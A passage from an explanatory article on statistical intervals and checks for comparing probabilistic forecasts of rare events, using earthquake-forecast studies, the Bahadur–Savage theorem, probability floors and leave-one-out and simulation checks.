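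Real forecasts vary from cell to cell, so the event count alone doesn't determine the difference and the exact interval isn't available. Serafini and colleagues tested the usual normal interval on a published forecast for Italy, which gives each of 8,993 cells a probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 4.95 or more between 2010 and 2014. They treated this forecast as the truth and compared it with copies made by multiplying every probability by a single factor, ranging from 0.001 to 7. For each factor they simulated 10,000 sets of earthquakes and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference.

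For log-loss, coverage ranged from 88% to 96%, but it was usually below 95% and reached that level only when the copy was more than six times too high. The researchers judged this good enough to use. They advised against the Brier score intervals, which were too narrow for some factors and too wide for others.

The Brier score failed because its total difference did not follow a bell curve. In simulations it was lopsided with two peaks, probably because the Brier score weights earthquakes unequally. If a copy of the forecast multiplies a small probability p by ω, an earthquake in that cell changes the difference in log-loss by ln ω, whatever p is. Every earthquake therefore counts the same, and the total depends mostly on how many there are. Under the Brier score the change is about 2(1 − ω)p, so an earthquake in a cell with a 1% chance counts a hundred times as much as one in a cell with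 a 0.01% chance. The total then depends largely on whether any earthquake struck one of the few cells with the highest probabilities, which would explain the two peaks.

These coverage figures are for earthquakes that strike each cell independently. Real earthquakes cluster, and Serafini and colleagues suggest using the Diebold–Mariano test to allow for this.

### A disaster that isn't in the sample

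Exact intervals work when everyone knows which event to look for. Log-loss has a worse problem, because a forecaster could incur an enormous loss on a kind of case that has not yet appeared in the test.

Suppose forecaster C uses a bell-curve formula that gives a disaster a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶ in every case, forecaster D always says 3%, and the true chance is one in a thousand. A test of 500 cases has a 61% chance of containing no disasters. If it contains none, C's log-loss is lower by 0.030 in every case, so the usual interval for the difference has zero width and favours C. But in a disaster C's log-loss would be 106 nats and D's only 3.5, so C's expected log-loss is 0.072 per case higher than D's.

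Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no formula can avoid this problem in general. Suppose a method gives intervals that contain the true mean at least 95% of the time for every possible source of data, including sources whose values can be arbitrarily large in either direction. Then, whatever the source, the interval must contain any given number at least 95% of the time, so its expected length is infinite.

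Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof, which works like this for paired differences:

1. Take a source of differences with a mean of 0.02 and a test of 1,000 cases, and name a number far away, such as −5.
2. Build a second source that copies the first, except that one time in a million it produces a huge negative difference, of about −5 million, which brings its mean to −5.
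3. The method must work for the second source too, so on its samples the interval contains −5 at least 95% of the time.
4. At least 99.9% of samples from the second source contain no huge value, and these look exactly like samples from the first. So on samples from the first source, the interval must contain −5 at least 94.9% of the time.
5. Make the huge value rarer and larger, and the 94.9% rises as close to 95% as you like.

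A difference of 5 million nats is absurd, but ruling it out requires knowledge about the forecasters that the 1,000 cases don't provide.

The theorem doesn't rule out the usual interval, because that interval doesn't have its stated coverage for every source. For any one source with finite variance, it becomes accurate once the sample is large enough, but how large depends on the source. A and B show how inaccurate it can be on a smaller sample. If the true event rate is 0.39%, they are equally good, yet 100 cases contain no event 68% of the time, and the usual test then favors B with 100% confidence. The same can happen in a test of a million cases, with a rarer event and a suitable pair of forecasts.

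Assuming a finite variance doesn't help unless you know a limit on it. Without one, a test that wrongly finds a difference at most 5% of the time can detect a real one at most 5% of the time, according to *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022). Existing methods assume a known range, a limit on the variance or a condition on the tail (*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, 2026). *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) makes an intermediate assumption, which limits how much of the variance may come from extreme values. Its intervals are finite, but their width depends on an effective sample size that can be much smaller than the number of cases.

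Log-loss can't go below zero, so a test can establish a lower bound on a single forecaster's expected log-loss, but not an upper bound without further assumptions.

### What a floor buys

A floor on forecast probabilities supplies the missing limit. Valid intervals then exist at any sample size. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simple one for independent values in a known range. Its half-width at the 95% level is

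range × √(ln 40/(2N))

With a floor of 0.001, differences on yes/no questions span 13.8 nats, so the half-width for 1,000 questions is 0.59, about 30 times Fay's lead over Gus. The formula allows for the possibility that every question has the largest difference the floor permits. *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) constructs intervals for data with a known range that are valid at every sample size and, in large samples, about as narrow as the usual ones.

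An analyst can also compute an interval from the forecasts themselves. On a yes/no question, the range of a paired difference is the gap between the two forecasts in log-odds. For Fay and Gus, this is 0.75 on the easy questions and 0.41 on the hard ones. Putting these ranges into the same inequality gives a half-width of 0.026, so the interval for Fay's lead runs from −0.007 to 0.044. This interval doesn't need a floor or a bell curve, and it is wider than the earlier ones because it assumes less. It covers only the questions in the test. The next batch might include a question on which her formula gives a forecast of 10⁻⁴⁶, and the theorem would then apply again.

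A floor also changes what the interval describes, as C and D show. The exact interval in the table uses event rates from 0 to 0.74%, the range compatible with 500 cases without an event.

| Floor | C's mean lead in the test | Exact 95% interval for C's expected lead | C's true expected lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.030 | −0.723 to 0.030 | −0.072 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.030 | −0.046 to 0.030 | 0.020 |
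| 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.004 to 0.029 | 0.026 |

Flooring forecasts at 0.001 turns an interval too wide to be useful into one that favours C, and that verdict is correct for the floored score. But the floor has replaced C's forecast of 10⁻⁴⁶ with 0.1%, which happens to be exactly right. Someone who relied on C's original forecast would refuse to pay even a trivial sum for protection against a disaster that happens once in a thousand cases.

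The floored interval is therefore reliable only for people who see the floored forecasts or would never act on such small risks. For anyone else, it is falsely reassuring about the forecast they use. A scorer can avoid this by publishing the floored probabilities as the forecast.

### Checks for few events

The simplest check is to report the number of events next to the number of cases, as in "1,000 cases, 3 events", so that readers can see when events are few. If there are several outcomes, each one needs its own event count.

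Another check is to recalculate the difference without each event in turn. Suppose Hana beats Ivan by 3.5 nats in total over 1,000 cases with six events. On one event she gains 5.0 nats over him, because she gave it 30% and he gave it 0.2%. Without that event, Ivan leads by 1.5 nats. The result then depends on one case, and a reader should know which one, whether its outcome was recorded correctly and whether Hana had a reason for her 30%. The recalculated score can't replace the full score, because leaving out events systematically favours forecasters who understate risks.

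Calculating what each forecaster would have lost if each case had gone the other way is also useful and requires no new data. It immediately shows the risk in C's forecasts. Her mean log-loss over 500 cases without an event is practically zero, but her loss on any one of them could have been 106.

Simulation tests whether the observed outcomes are plausible under a forecaster's own probabilities. The analyst draws thousands of artificial sets of outcomes from those probabilities, calculates a summary of each set, such as the number of events or the total log-loss, and checks where the real value falls among them. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), a benchmark for earthquake models based on neural networks, uses 10,000 simulations. Its example compares the number, locations and magnitudes of the earthquakes on one day in southern California with the simulated ones, and a forecast fails if the real value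 lies outside the middle 90% of the simulated values.

The binomial formula gives the answer for A and B without simulation. If A is right, 100 cases contain no event 37% of the time, and if B is right, 90% of the time, so seeing no events is consistent with both forecasts. Two events would count against B, since two or more occur only 0.5% of the time if B is right, but 26% of the time if A is right.

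Passing such a test means little when events are few. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) applied the standard tests to Italian forecasts, and the magnitude test rejected none of them over periods of 5 to 57 years. The forecasts had very similar magnitude distributions, and the test had little power to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. The study also warns that running several tests calls for a joint limit, just as using several intervals does.

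The most useful check can be made before the outcomes are known. Serafini and colleagues recommend using the forecasts and the expected number of events to calculate whether the planned test could distinguish the forecasts at all. A test of A and B on 100 cases fails this check. The exact interval would favour A only if three or more events occurred, which has an 8% chance if A is right, and it could not favour B whatever the outcomes.
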